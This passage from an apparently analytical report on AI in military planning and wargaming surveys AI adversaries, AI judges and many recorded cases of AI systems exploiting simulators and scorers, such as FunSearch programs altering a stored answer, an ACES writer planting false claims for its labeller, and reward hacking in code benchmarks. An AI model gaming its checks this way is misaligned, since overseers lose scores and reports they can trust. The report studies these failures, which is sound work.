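George Mason University's National Security Institute found roughly the opposite problem. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in November 2025 in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform and its naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and the allies had to agree on a response.

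The AI was good at applying pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés recognised this mix of tactics from real Russian behaviour, and the tactics left them divided over whether to keep pushing or hold back.

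But the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the AI too calm and orderly. It never made a direct nuclear threat and never did anything disproportionate or theatrical. Its plans never ran into supply problems, corruption or bad information passed up the chain of command. It also got basic facts wrong. For example, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

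Some of the caution came from the institute's prompt, which penalised escalation to reflect the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe also suspects that language models tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers because of the text they learn from. One game isn't enough to separate the two causes. The reviewers could only judge whether the behaviour was plausible, because nobody could check what the Kremlin would really have done.

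League and Dawson's result and the Arctic game together suggest that the designer's instructions strongly affect how aggressive an AI enemy is. Nuclear war followed an explicit aim in one game, and caution followed an explicit penalty in the other. This is a hypothesis, because the games used different scenarios and rules, but a claim such as "AI players escalate" is too simple to guide the design of a simulator.

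### How a plan picks up its opponent's habits

Suppose that a cautious language model plays the patrol in the convoy example. The convoy can take the ridge road, which avoids the patrol, or drive through the valley with two armed vehicles in front as a show of force. If the patrol backs off, the valley plan succeeds 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the plan succeeds 30% of the time. The AI patrol backs off in 95% of runs, while a real patrol would do so in 60%. (These figures are invented.)

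| Convoy's plan | Success against the AI patrol | Success against the real patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 75% | 75% |
| Valley road with a show of force | 87% | 66% |

The cycle selects the show of force, which is the worse plan. Further revision will probably make the plan worse still, because the critic will suggest cheaper ways to frighten the patrol, such as replacing the armed vehicles with trucks that look armed. The cycle produces plans that rely on bluff because the simulated enemy is easy to bluff, even though nobody instructed it to do so. The valley plan is better in reality only if the real patrol backs off more than 75% of the time.

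An opponent that is too aggressive distorts plans in the other direction. If the enemy attacks whatever the convoy does, leaving the enemy a way out doesn't improve a plan's results, so the revision cycle will replace that feature with more firepower.

More runs don't remove such a bias, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. The problem may get worse if the same language model also writes the plan, because the plan will tend to anticipate that model's replies. None of these studies tested that combination.

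A thinking enemy may also change its behaviour once it knows it faces a machine. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan, the team playing China was willing to move more aggressively against a US National Security Council run by AI. The players were Americans, so they may have projected their own thinking onto China. Still, an opponent can use what it knows about an AI player's habits.

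### Unfamiliar opponents and false reports

An agent trained by long practice may be no safer a choice of opponent than a chatbot, even though it has learned to win. In the capture-the-flag study, programs tuned against five opponents did much worse against five new ones. Tests under deliberately hostile conditions have found larger failures.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tested agents that command forces in two StarCraft II battles, a defensive battle and a river crossing with the same scoring rules as the one used for COA-GPT. The agents had trained on accurate information, but the researchers assumed that an enemy could slightly alter the reports the agents received. In most cases, even very small changes made the typical score fall steeply.

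In the river-crossing battle, one agent sent its troops to places where there was no enemy. Its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, ended with 2% of their health, while the enemy's aircraft kept 77%. The share of battles in which the agent's side finished in better shape than the enemy also dropped sharply. An agent with much less training scored lower to begin with but lost less under attack, apparently because small changes in its information rarely changed its decisions. In this test, a high score without an attack did not indicate robustness, and may have come with greater vulnerability.

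This was a harsh test, because the attacker had full knowledge of the agent's internal workings and could alter the agent's information directly, which a plan in a simulator usually can't do. Attacks have also worked in the board game Go, where the attacker can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human, won more than 97% of its games against it. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. Tseng and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

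The Go result is probably more relevant to planning. Repeatedly revising a plan against a trained opponent does not favor sound moves over moves that only confuse the software. It is less likely to find the confusing moves, though, because it involves far fewer attempts than the Go attackers made. Beating a very strong simulated enemy is therefore weaker evidence of a good plan than it sounds.

Language models also do badly with false information. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 with complete information, 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict, whereas a careful officer would have suspected both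 reports.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the study had no human comparison, and people would also make worse decisions with so many false reports. For a simulator, the behaviour that caused the fall matters more than its size. If a simulated enemy believes whichever report it happens to pick, deception will work more often than it should, and revised plans will come to depend on feints.

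### What AI critics overlook

A critic can only correct the problems it finds. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models identify what matters in mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its tasks, limits and risks. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Some requirements describe mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

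The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. For points that a good brief should include, the researchers pooled the results of the sixteen main models:

| Where the point comes from | Share of points that the briefs covered |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | 49% |
| Inferred, and not stated anywhere | 33% |

About six in ten of the failures were omissions. In a scenario about Cuba, for instance, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the documents three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The brief also listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of killings in another, but it did not explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

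The models did best on constraints, covering 72% of the points, and worst on the information a commander would need for later decisions, covering 31%. More reasoning made little difference, as no model's score changed by more than 0.08 between low and high effort.

These weaknesses would matter in a critic. A simulated run shows the critic what went wrong in that run, but many of the most important problems involve things the simulator leaves out. Finding them requires asking, for example, what happens if a partner refuses access to a port, or whether the patrol would really turn back at the bridge. Both questions require inference from stated facts, which the models did worst at.

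But MA-Bench tests how well models write a mission analysis, which comes before anyone writes a course of action. A model that omits a point from its own analysis may still notice when someone else's plan omits it. The study also has no briefs written by people, because a planning team would need a week or more to write one. A hurried staff might score below 62%. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning tools and leads the Thunderforge project, so the company has a commercial interest in how such tools are measured. The low scores are unlikely to help it sell them, though, and it has released the data for others to check.

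### How closely AI judges agree with planners

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded the 1,020 briefs in the benchmark against the experts' list of requirements. To check its grading, four trained military planners independently graded a sample of 190 requirements. They split two to two on 26. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority 78% of the time.

Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.54. The planners often disagreed with each other, and pairs of them averaged only 0.43. Comparing these two figures favors the judge, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. A fairer test leaves out each planner in turn and compares both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. On that test, the judge did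 slightly worse than a typical planner, with an average kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.52 for the planners.

Agreement was weakest on the most serious mistakes, at 64% with a kappa of 0.21, though the sample contained only 22 such items. Agreement was low partly because "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, which confused the graders. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected thirteen items. Still, a critic's main job is to catch serious mistakes, and there is little evidence that an AI judge can do this reliably.

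The judge was also given the correct answer for each requirement, which a critic in a planning cycle would not have. Results in *WARBENCH* suggest how much such help matters. Five models judged whether decisions in 27 scenarios broke the laws of war. With a checklist written by legal experts, they matched the human verdict 89% of the time on average and wrongly judged 6% of the lawful decisions unlawful. Without the checklist, they matched it 71% of the time and misjudged 20% of the lawful decisions. The sample is small, but all five models did worse without the checklist.

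An expert can write a checklist for the laws of war because the principles are known in advance. It is much harder to list everything that could be wrong with a plan nobody has seen, particularly one that has drifted from normal practice over twenty rounds of revision.

### Length, wording and authorship

A reviser may be able to get a better verdict from an AI critic by writing more, without improving the plan. In the main MA-Bench test, which discarded everything after the first 3,000 words of a brief, the correlation between the average length of a model's briefs and its score was 0.26. Without the limit, the correlation was 0.70, and eighteen of the twenty models scored higher. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562 with briefs three times as long.

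Much of this gain is probably real, since a longer brief can cover more of the required points and the judge gave no credit for style. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't prove that padding would raise any one model's score. But apart from the fixed limit, the score didn't penalize length, so an automatic reviser would have an incentive to keep adding contingencies until the order was too long for a tired company commander to read. A word limit is a simple remedy, and in this test the ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers removed it, which suggests that the limit doesn't distort the comparison much.

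Researchers have also found that AI judges can favour text by their own model, or an answer because of its position in a list. In MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 grade the same 216 briefs, and found almost no favouritism towards models from the judge's own company. Each judge's generosity to those models differed from the other judges' by −0.029 to +0.005, on a scale where the main models scored from 0.30 to 0.57. Detailed requirements probably leave judges little room for taste. *WARBENCH* used three of the graded models as judges and reports no similar check.

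The wording of the judge's instructions had a larger effect. With softer scoring rules, GPT-5.6 agreed with the planners' majority 73% of the time instead of 78%. The wording of the text under review can matter too. In Wahi's example, a revised prompt got a favorable judgment from an AI judge by using the vocabulary that the judge tended to favor.

That case involved revision aimed at the judge, while the models in MA-Bench wrote their briefs without feedback from the judges, so the favouritism result is only partly reassuring. A judge can score text fairly when the writer hasn't seen its verdicts, yet score too generously when a reviser has seen twenty of them. Using several AI judges would help only if they have different weaknesses. The three judges in MA-Bench ranked the models very similarly, which could mean that they were all right or that they shared the same weaknesses.

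### Language models as referees and advisers

The US Army War College has used language models to help referee a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a September 2025 article in War Room, the college's online journal, Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield describe how student teams submitted written plans of five to ten pages. Instructors gave both sides' plans to a model, which looked for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome.

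The instructors didn't tell the model how to decide, and it settled on three criteria: how well a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how well it involved allies. According to the paper, these generally mirror the college's curriculum, and the instructors had loaded the model with course material. Rewarding students for applying the course is reasonable in a classroom, but in an automated cycle the same referee would reward plans for resembling the course, and a reviser could get a better result by adding paragraphs about allies that would change nothing in a real operation.

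For large battles, the instructors decided who won, and the model then estimated losses to fit that result. After one landing, it estimated that two Chinese amphibious brigades had lost about 70% of their strength, a figure that could be mistaken for the output of a combat model. The instructors also reviewed every report and removed invented details before the students saw it. They call the exercise a success because students spent their time planning instead of learning rules. Nobody measured whether the outcomes were realistic, so the exercise supports using a language model as a referee's assistant but provides little evidence about using one as the referee.

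One trial has tested whether AI advice on courses of action helps the person receiving it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports this study by the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Ten CAE employees used a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to respond to intruders, attacks and false alarms at a simulated site. Each worked both with and without an assistant that suggested the next step and answered questions.

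| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 threats: investigated | 100% | 96% |
| 5 threats: resolved | 80% | 76% |
| 14 threats: investigated | 84% | 67% |
| 14 threats: resolved | 42% | 41% |

Only the fall from 84% to 67% was statistically significant. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time to watch the site and may explain the fall. Most of the suggestions seemed sensible to the researchers, though they didn't measure accuracy. So reasonable advice can still make people do worse if they have to stop and read it.

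The participants had no military experience, the task was simple, and the assistant was a text window with no information about where the units were. A better design might well help trained officers. But the trial also exposed faults that a better interface wouldn't fix. When a participant asked if more armed units were available, the assistant answered yes, although it had information that there was only one. A planner who asks an AI critic a leading question could get similar agreement.

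The assistant could also reveal threats that hadn't happened yet, because the model that wrote its overall plan had read the scenario's configuration files. The developers instructed it not to, but the instruction did not always work. People noticed because they were looking for faults. In an automated cycle, a critic with the same access could fit a plan to the enemy's script without inferring it from replays, and the only visible sign would be a higher score.

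## Recorded cases of AI exploiting a simulator

Even without access to the enemy's script, a search can raise its score unfairly by exploiting faults that the simulator's makers missed. The recorded faults fall into four types. The first is broken physics, where the simulator allows something impossible, such as a tank driving up a cliff. The second is a missing consequence, where the action is possible but the simulator leaves out something real people would suffer because of it. The third is a gap in the rules, which permits a move the rules' authors didn't anticipate. The fourth is a scoring fault, where the scoring program awards points for something other than success.

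### Eurisko's fleets

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, won a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller with a fleet he had developed using his program Eurisko. Each player designed up to 100 warships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that each ship had about 50 adjustable features, and that the designs, rather than tactics, decided most battles. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships, and most players brought roughly that.

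Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start with. The program altered it, threw out illegal designs, simulated a battle against an earlier version, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules for the next round. This is a cycle of planning, simulating and revising, with a fleet as the plan. It ran for some 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Each morning Lenat deleted the rules he thought were wrong.

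Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost only 5. But the enemy had just 20 ships, and after five exchanges they were all gone.

Using many cheap ships might also be a sound idea in a real navy. Other features of Eurisko's fleet worked only because of gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. A ship that needed 99 people and carried 99 would drop to 10, but one carrying 101 would drop to 100 and fight on as before. After a lifeboat survived a lost battle, Eurisko also found that normal weapons couldn't hit a tiny, very agile ship. Such a ship could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs and returned to start the battle again. Lenat's last opponent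 surrendered when Lenat explained this.

The organisers closed one gap in the rules for 1982 by banning repairs. Lenat ran Eurisko on the new rules and won again with another design that most players thought absurd, this time fast ships with no armour. For 1983, the organisers planned to ban drop tanks, fuel tanks that a ship can throw away to gain speed. Lenat told Johnson that they also asked him not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

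Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and pointed out that any 100-page model of the real world will be incomplete. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, though he thought neither could have won alone.

A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, suspects that 40% is too much credit for Lenat's software, because he was promoting it. Another suggests that any program able to play thousands of battles would have found good fleets. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, which suggests that a person could find the main idea too.

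In a forum thread titled *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one Traveller player argues that the referees should have disqualified the 1981 fleet for relying on drop tanks. Another replies that the rules allowed drop tanks until 1983, and Lenat's paper supports this by listing their removal among the changes for that year. The thread also reproduces a list of the winning fleet, which matches Lenat's total of 96 ships. None of the crew sizes on the list is 101, so the crew trick may come from a different design. Lenat's account of the 1982 tournament doesn't include the popular story that that year's fleet sank its own damaged ships to stay fast.

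The evidence that Lenat won by exploiting the rules is good, because he described the loopholes in detail and the organisers changed the rules. The evidence for how much Eurisko contributed comes almost entirely from Lenat, including most of what Johnson reports. That evidence may improve because, according to the forum post *Eurisko lives*, hobbyists recovered the program from Stanford's archives after Lenat's death, got it running again, and have promised to release the Traveller part.

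### Tanks on impassable ground

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes training agents to command a brigade in a modified version of StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military planning simulator. In early experiments, an agent discovered that a fault in the simulated physics let armoured vehicles cross terrain that should have been impassable.

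The paper doesn't specify which simulator had the fault, but both scoring systems would have rewarded using it. The StarCraft version, which used the same points system as the later COA-GPT experiment, rewarded units for crossing a dry riverbed that was meant to be passable at only a few places. OpSim subtracted points at every step according to the distance from the objective, so a short cut would have reduced the penalty.

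People discovered the fault only when they examined what the agent was doing. Goecks and colleagues warn that researchers often miss such exploits during training and find them only by carefully inspecting the finished agent's behaviour. They don't describe the repair, but they are hopeful that learning agents can be a tool to "detect and strengthen simulators". That is fair if someone inspects the agent's behaviour, but programmers who see only the score would mistake crossing a cliff for a better plan.

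Fixing one flaw in a simulator is rarely enough to stop AI systems from exploiting it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, including an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever, because the playground had no edge. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the boundary walls at just the right angle, and the seekers learned to "surf" over the hiders' defences on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

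In another case, two researchers trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. The researchers explained that the agent tends to seek out situations unlike those the network learned from, where the network's predictions are wrong. The fast copy of a military simulator that BAE Systems is building for SCEPTER could have the same weakness.

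### Costs that nobody wrote down

When a simulator leaves out the harm an action would do, the flaw is harder to find because nothing impossible happens. *AI Finds A Way* describes how researchers trained a program to control the magnets of a fusion reactor in Switzerland. The program held the plasma steady, which the reactor's physicists had doubted was possible, but it used coils intended for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists recognised the danger and asked the researchers not to use that strategy again. The researchers then removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it.

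The strategy worked on the real reactor, so it would have passed a test of plasma stability. A military plan could have the same fault. If the simulator leaves out fatigue, a plan that keeps crews awake for 40 hours may succeed in the simulator and even in its first real operation, then leave the unit unable to fight the next day. Simulators can also leave out the difficulty of getting information, as in DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, where the AI pilot had perfect information about its opponent.

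It can be difficult to tell whether a good result depends on something the agent's reward leaves out. In OpSim, the Army laboratory's trained agent lost an average of 0.4 units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4. Enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent did this by fighting only with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles while protecting its weaker units. That may be good tactics, but the agent's reward counted only damage, losses and distance from the objective. It did not count fuel or ammunition, although OpSim tracks both.

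### Two StarCraft exploits

Dharna and colleagues report two more cases from a StarCraft II research benchmark in which each soldier in a small battle is a separate agent. In the first, the agents' reward kept rising and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running outside the area in which they had control. The game then handed the soldiers back to its built-in AI, which was quite good at fighting and won the battle for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

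This was a gap in the rules, because nothing prohibited leaving and the agents were rewarded for winning by any means. The physics and the scoring both worked correctly. Something similar could happen in a planning cycle if units without orders fell back on the simulator's default behaviour. A plan that gave its best units no orders might then score well because the simulator's programmers had written good defaults, which a real battalion wouldn't have.

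The second case was a scoring fault. The benchmark rewarded agents for damaging enemy soldiers or their shields, and the shields of one faction grow back. Instead of killing these enemies, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. The researchers had added points for damage because points for victory alone gave the agents too little guidance early in training. Most scores for complex tasks need extra rewards like this, and each one gives agents something else to exploit.

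### Language models and the programs that check them

Case reports show that exploitation happens, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose accounts because they were surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the reports suggest. To measure it, researchers have to check many results against a second standard that the search has no access to. They have done this mainly with language models that write computer code, which is also the closest match to a planning cycle because in both, a program runs and scores what the model writes.

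*SpecBench* (2026) defines reward hacking, its term for exploiting the score, in a way that would carry over directly to military plans. An agent repeatedly edits a program, runs a public test and keeps the most promising versions. A private test then measures the result in more realistic use. In 43 of the tasks, the agent tries to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The researchers count it as reward hacking if the kernel is faster in the public test but is no faster, or fails, when it is part of a full AI training job.

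This definition includes cheating, but also real improvements that don't help overall. A kernel could run faster in isolation without speeding up the whole job. The distinction matters little to a commander, because neither kind of improvement would transfer.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how training changes the rate of exploitation. It trained small language models on tasks that they could solve either honestly or by exploiting the checker, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. One model's rate rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. Across the models, 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. Rates were lower on a harder set of problems.

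These figures probably overstate the risk in a typical planning cycle, which doesn't retrain the language model. They also come from small models in a setting designed to make exploitation possible. But at the upper end of that range, two in five apparently successful solutions were suspect, so a passing score can be weak evidence that a solution is sound.

Better tests help but don't solve the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined a popular test of AI-written kernels with a fairer speed baseline and hidden correctness tests. Two AI judges then read the code, and the researchers confirmed six exploits that had survived both changes. The judges looked for tricks such as skipping a required calculation or relying on special features of the test inputs. The second trick is like a convoy plan that works only because the simulated patrol always turns round at the bridge.

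*AI Finds A Way* describes several older exploits. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind project from 2023, a language model wrote programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. One program found the correct answer that the evaluator had stored in the computer's memory for comparison and replaced it with one that was easier to match. Others returned the wrong kind of number to disrupt the scoring code.

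A 2024 system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills they required, to collect as many combinations of skills as possible. In one test, the writer began adding comments claiming that its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the labeller accepted the claims without checking the code. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. A military plan whose text describes it as robust and well supplied could mislead an AI critic in the same way.

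Language models can also guide a search to exploits that weaker searches miss. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for whatever a language model judged to be progress. The agent appeared to complete a hard task, reaching a character called the Oracle several levels down, 40% of the time. It actually stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a monster next to it happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. Earlier agents had never found this trick. A simulator that has worked well with one planner may therefore still have faults that a better planner will find.

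### What a reviewer would notice

In most of these cases, researchers caught the exploit by watching what the system did, but an officer approving a plan may see only the plan and its score. Whether the exploit is visible in the written plan depends largely on the type of exploit.

| Type | Recorded case | Possible military version | What a reviewer would probably think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken physics | Armour crosses impassable terrain | A route over a marked obstacle | This is a mistake |
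| Missing cost | Fusion program strains the reactor | An attack with no time to rest | Bold, unless they know the cost |
| Gap in the rules | A crew of 101 on a ship that needs 99 | Two spare people in each crew | Sensible precaution |
| Scoring fault, within the battle | Agents let enemy shields recover | Repeated hit-and-run raids | Good tactics |
| Scoring fault, in the software | Program alters the stored answer | Nothing visible in the orders | Nothing |

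Errors in the simulator's physics are the easiest to spot, at least when they involve movement, because anyone with a map can see that a route goes over a cliff. But if the plan includes only "seize the far bank by 04:00" and the simulator picks the route, the cliff won't appear in the plan. Errors in what sensors can detect are harder to spot than errors in movement, because an order to halt behind a ridge looks reasonable whether or not the simulator models sound.

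When a simulator leaves out the downside of an action or has a gap in its rules, a plan that exploits the omission is more likely to be mistaken for skill. A specialist in the relevant field can catch the problem, as the physicists did, but only if they see the plan. Tampering with the scoring software leaves no trace in the orders. This is mainly a risk when a language model writes code that the simulator runs, and the risk is much lower when the model can only enter routes and times in a fixed form.

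*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares revising a model's written instructions with retraining the model, and has an AI judge look for a stated plan to exploit the score. When the instructions are revised, the judge reads them directly, and as the title indicates, they tend to state the exploit plainly. This is somewhat encouraging, but a military plan may reveal less, because an order to halt 300 metres before the bridge at 01:40 doesn't include the reason it works. If the cycle kept the critic's reasons for each change, a reviewer could see that the halt depends on the patrol turning round.

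Strangeness is also an unreliable warning of an exploit. Experienced Traveller players jeered at Lenat's fleets in both years because they noticed the fleets were odd but took this for incompetence. That judgment was wrong for the game, though it might have been right for a real navy.

### Looking for exploits on purpose

DARPA paid researchers to find imbalances of this kind. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) announced that nine teams would use AI to look for the tactics and rule changes "most destabilizing to the game" in commercial video games. Defense Daily reported that each team had an 18-month contract worth $1 million. Each team would build an AI to unbalance one game, then test whether it could unbalance a second without modification. The programme manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped to apply the methods to the simulated wargames that the Pentagon uses for training.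 Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020) reports a further hope that later tools might help commanders break real opponents.

John Breeden, a columnist for Nextgov, doubted that a general method was possible. He argued that each game is different and that players soon discover any flaw, which the developer then repairs. His example was a mass attack with cheap troops at the start of a StarCraft match, which used to win often but now fails easily because everybody expects it. Military simulators have far fewer users than commercial games do, and so fewer people to find their flaws.

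Gamebreaker's aim was sensible, because an imbalance in a wargame is worth investigating whatever its cause. A tactic that always wins may reveal a real weakness in the enemy's forces or a bad rule in the game. The search doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone has to investigate before anyone uses the tactic. An automated planning cycle skips that investigation and scores the tactic highly either way.

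Some strange results also turn out to be right, so rejecting all of them could discard real discoveries. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn had a program search a simulator for new experiments with entangled light particles. He calculated that his equipment could produce at most 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a way to produce 10, which looked like a bug. After several days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about. Laboratories have since confirmed some of the predictions that came from it.

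FunSearch's programs tampered with the evaluator, but the project also found the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the most points you can choose in a grid without any three lying on a line. Mathematicians can check a proposed set of points exactly, so they could tell the discovery from the tricks. Military planners have no such check for a strange plan, and rechecking its score doesn't provide one.

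## Comparisons with real flight and real battles

The closest thing to such a check is to try in the real world what worked in the simulator and measure the difference. Military staffs can seldom do this with a battle plan, but engineers can do it with an aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA have spent several years moving AI pilots from simulated dogfights into a real fighter jet. Nobody can stage a whole campaign as a test, so analysts compare combat models with past wars.

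### Five wins in a simulator

In August 2020, an AI pilot called Falco fought an experienced F-16 instructor in the last event of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and won 5–0. Falco had trained for about five weeks on billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 AI agents. An evenly matched pilot would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights, so the result probably wasn't luck.

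The set-up probably explains part of it. Falco always had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains. It did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide rather than by firing a gun, so its developers didn't have to teach it when to fire. Real bullets take time to arrive and scatter on the way, so very steady aim is probably worth less in the air than in the simulator. The human pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the physical strain of hard turns.

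Both aircraft also routinely broke the safety rules for training flights, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict nearly head-on gun shots. Banger said that pilots form habits from these rules and that the AI could exploit them. This advantage might carry over to a real war, where the rules wouldn't apply.

Dan Javorsek, who ran both the trials and Gamebreaker, didn't rule out a flaw in the simulator, saying the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the runner-up also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. The perfect records of two separately built agents could mean that AI pilots were already better than people or that the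 simulator suited them, and more simulated fights could not have settled which.

### What changed in the air

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that an AI can fly while safety pilots on board stand ready to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 AI-controlled flights in December 2022, all against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), which quotes him, gives no figures for these differences.

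Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by an engineer at one of the companies involved, reports that pilots in early flight tests found the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built that limit into the training, and the agent's precision and safety improved in the next tests. Before an agent flew, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of offensive matches in simulation and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. This agent had presumably met both marks, so the fault had not shown up in its simulated scores.

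The X-62A team included real flights in its cycle of simulation and revision. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some of these changes probably added safety rules that the 2020 agents didn't have to follow, so the total doesn't measure simulator error. But it does show that real flights, as well as simulation, shaped the AI that eventually fought a human pilot in the air.

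Those fights took place over two weeks in September 2023. The X-62A and a piloted F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the AI won and said that the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

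The closest thing to a published score comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while three versions of the AI flew about a dozen engagements. He said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) that it was "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but he considered the technology "not quite ready yet".

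The apparently large drop from 5–0 in the simulator to roughly even in the air is not a reliable measure of how much performance was lost in transfer. The AI in the jet was different software and had to obey safety rules, and Kendall gave an impression rather than a count. A proper measurement would compare the same agent's win rate against the same pilots, under the same rules, in the simulator and in the air. The Air Force and DARPA don't seem to have published one.

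*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares a drone-racing policy that learned by competing against another drone with a baseline policy. Both were trained in simulation and then flown on a real copy of the track. The average real speed differed from the simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second for the competitive policy and 0.76 for the baseline. Neither policy crashed or collided in the simulator, so a score based on simulated crashes would have rated them equally safe. In real flight, the competitive policy had substantially lower failure and collision rates than the baseline.

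### The 2026 flights

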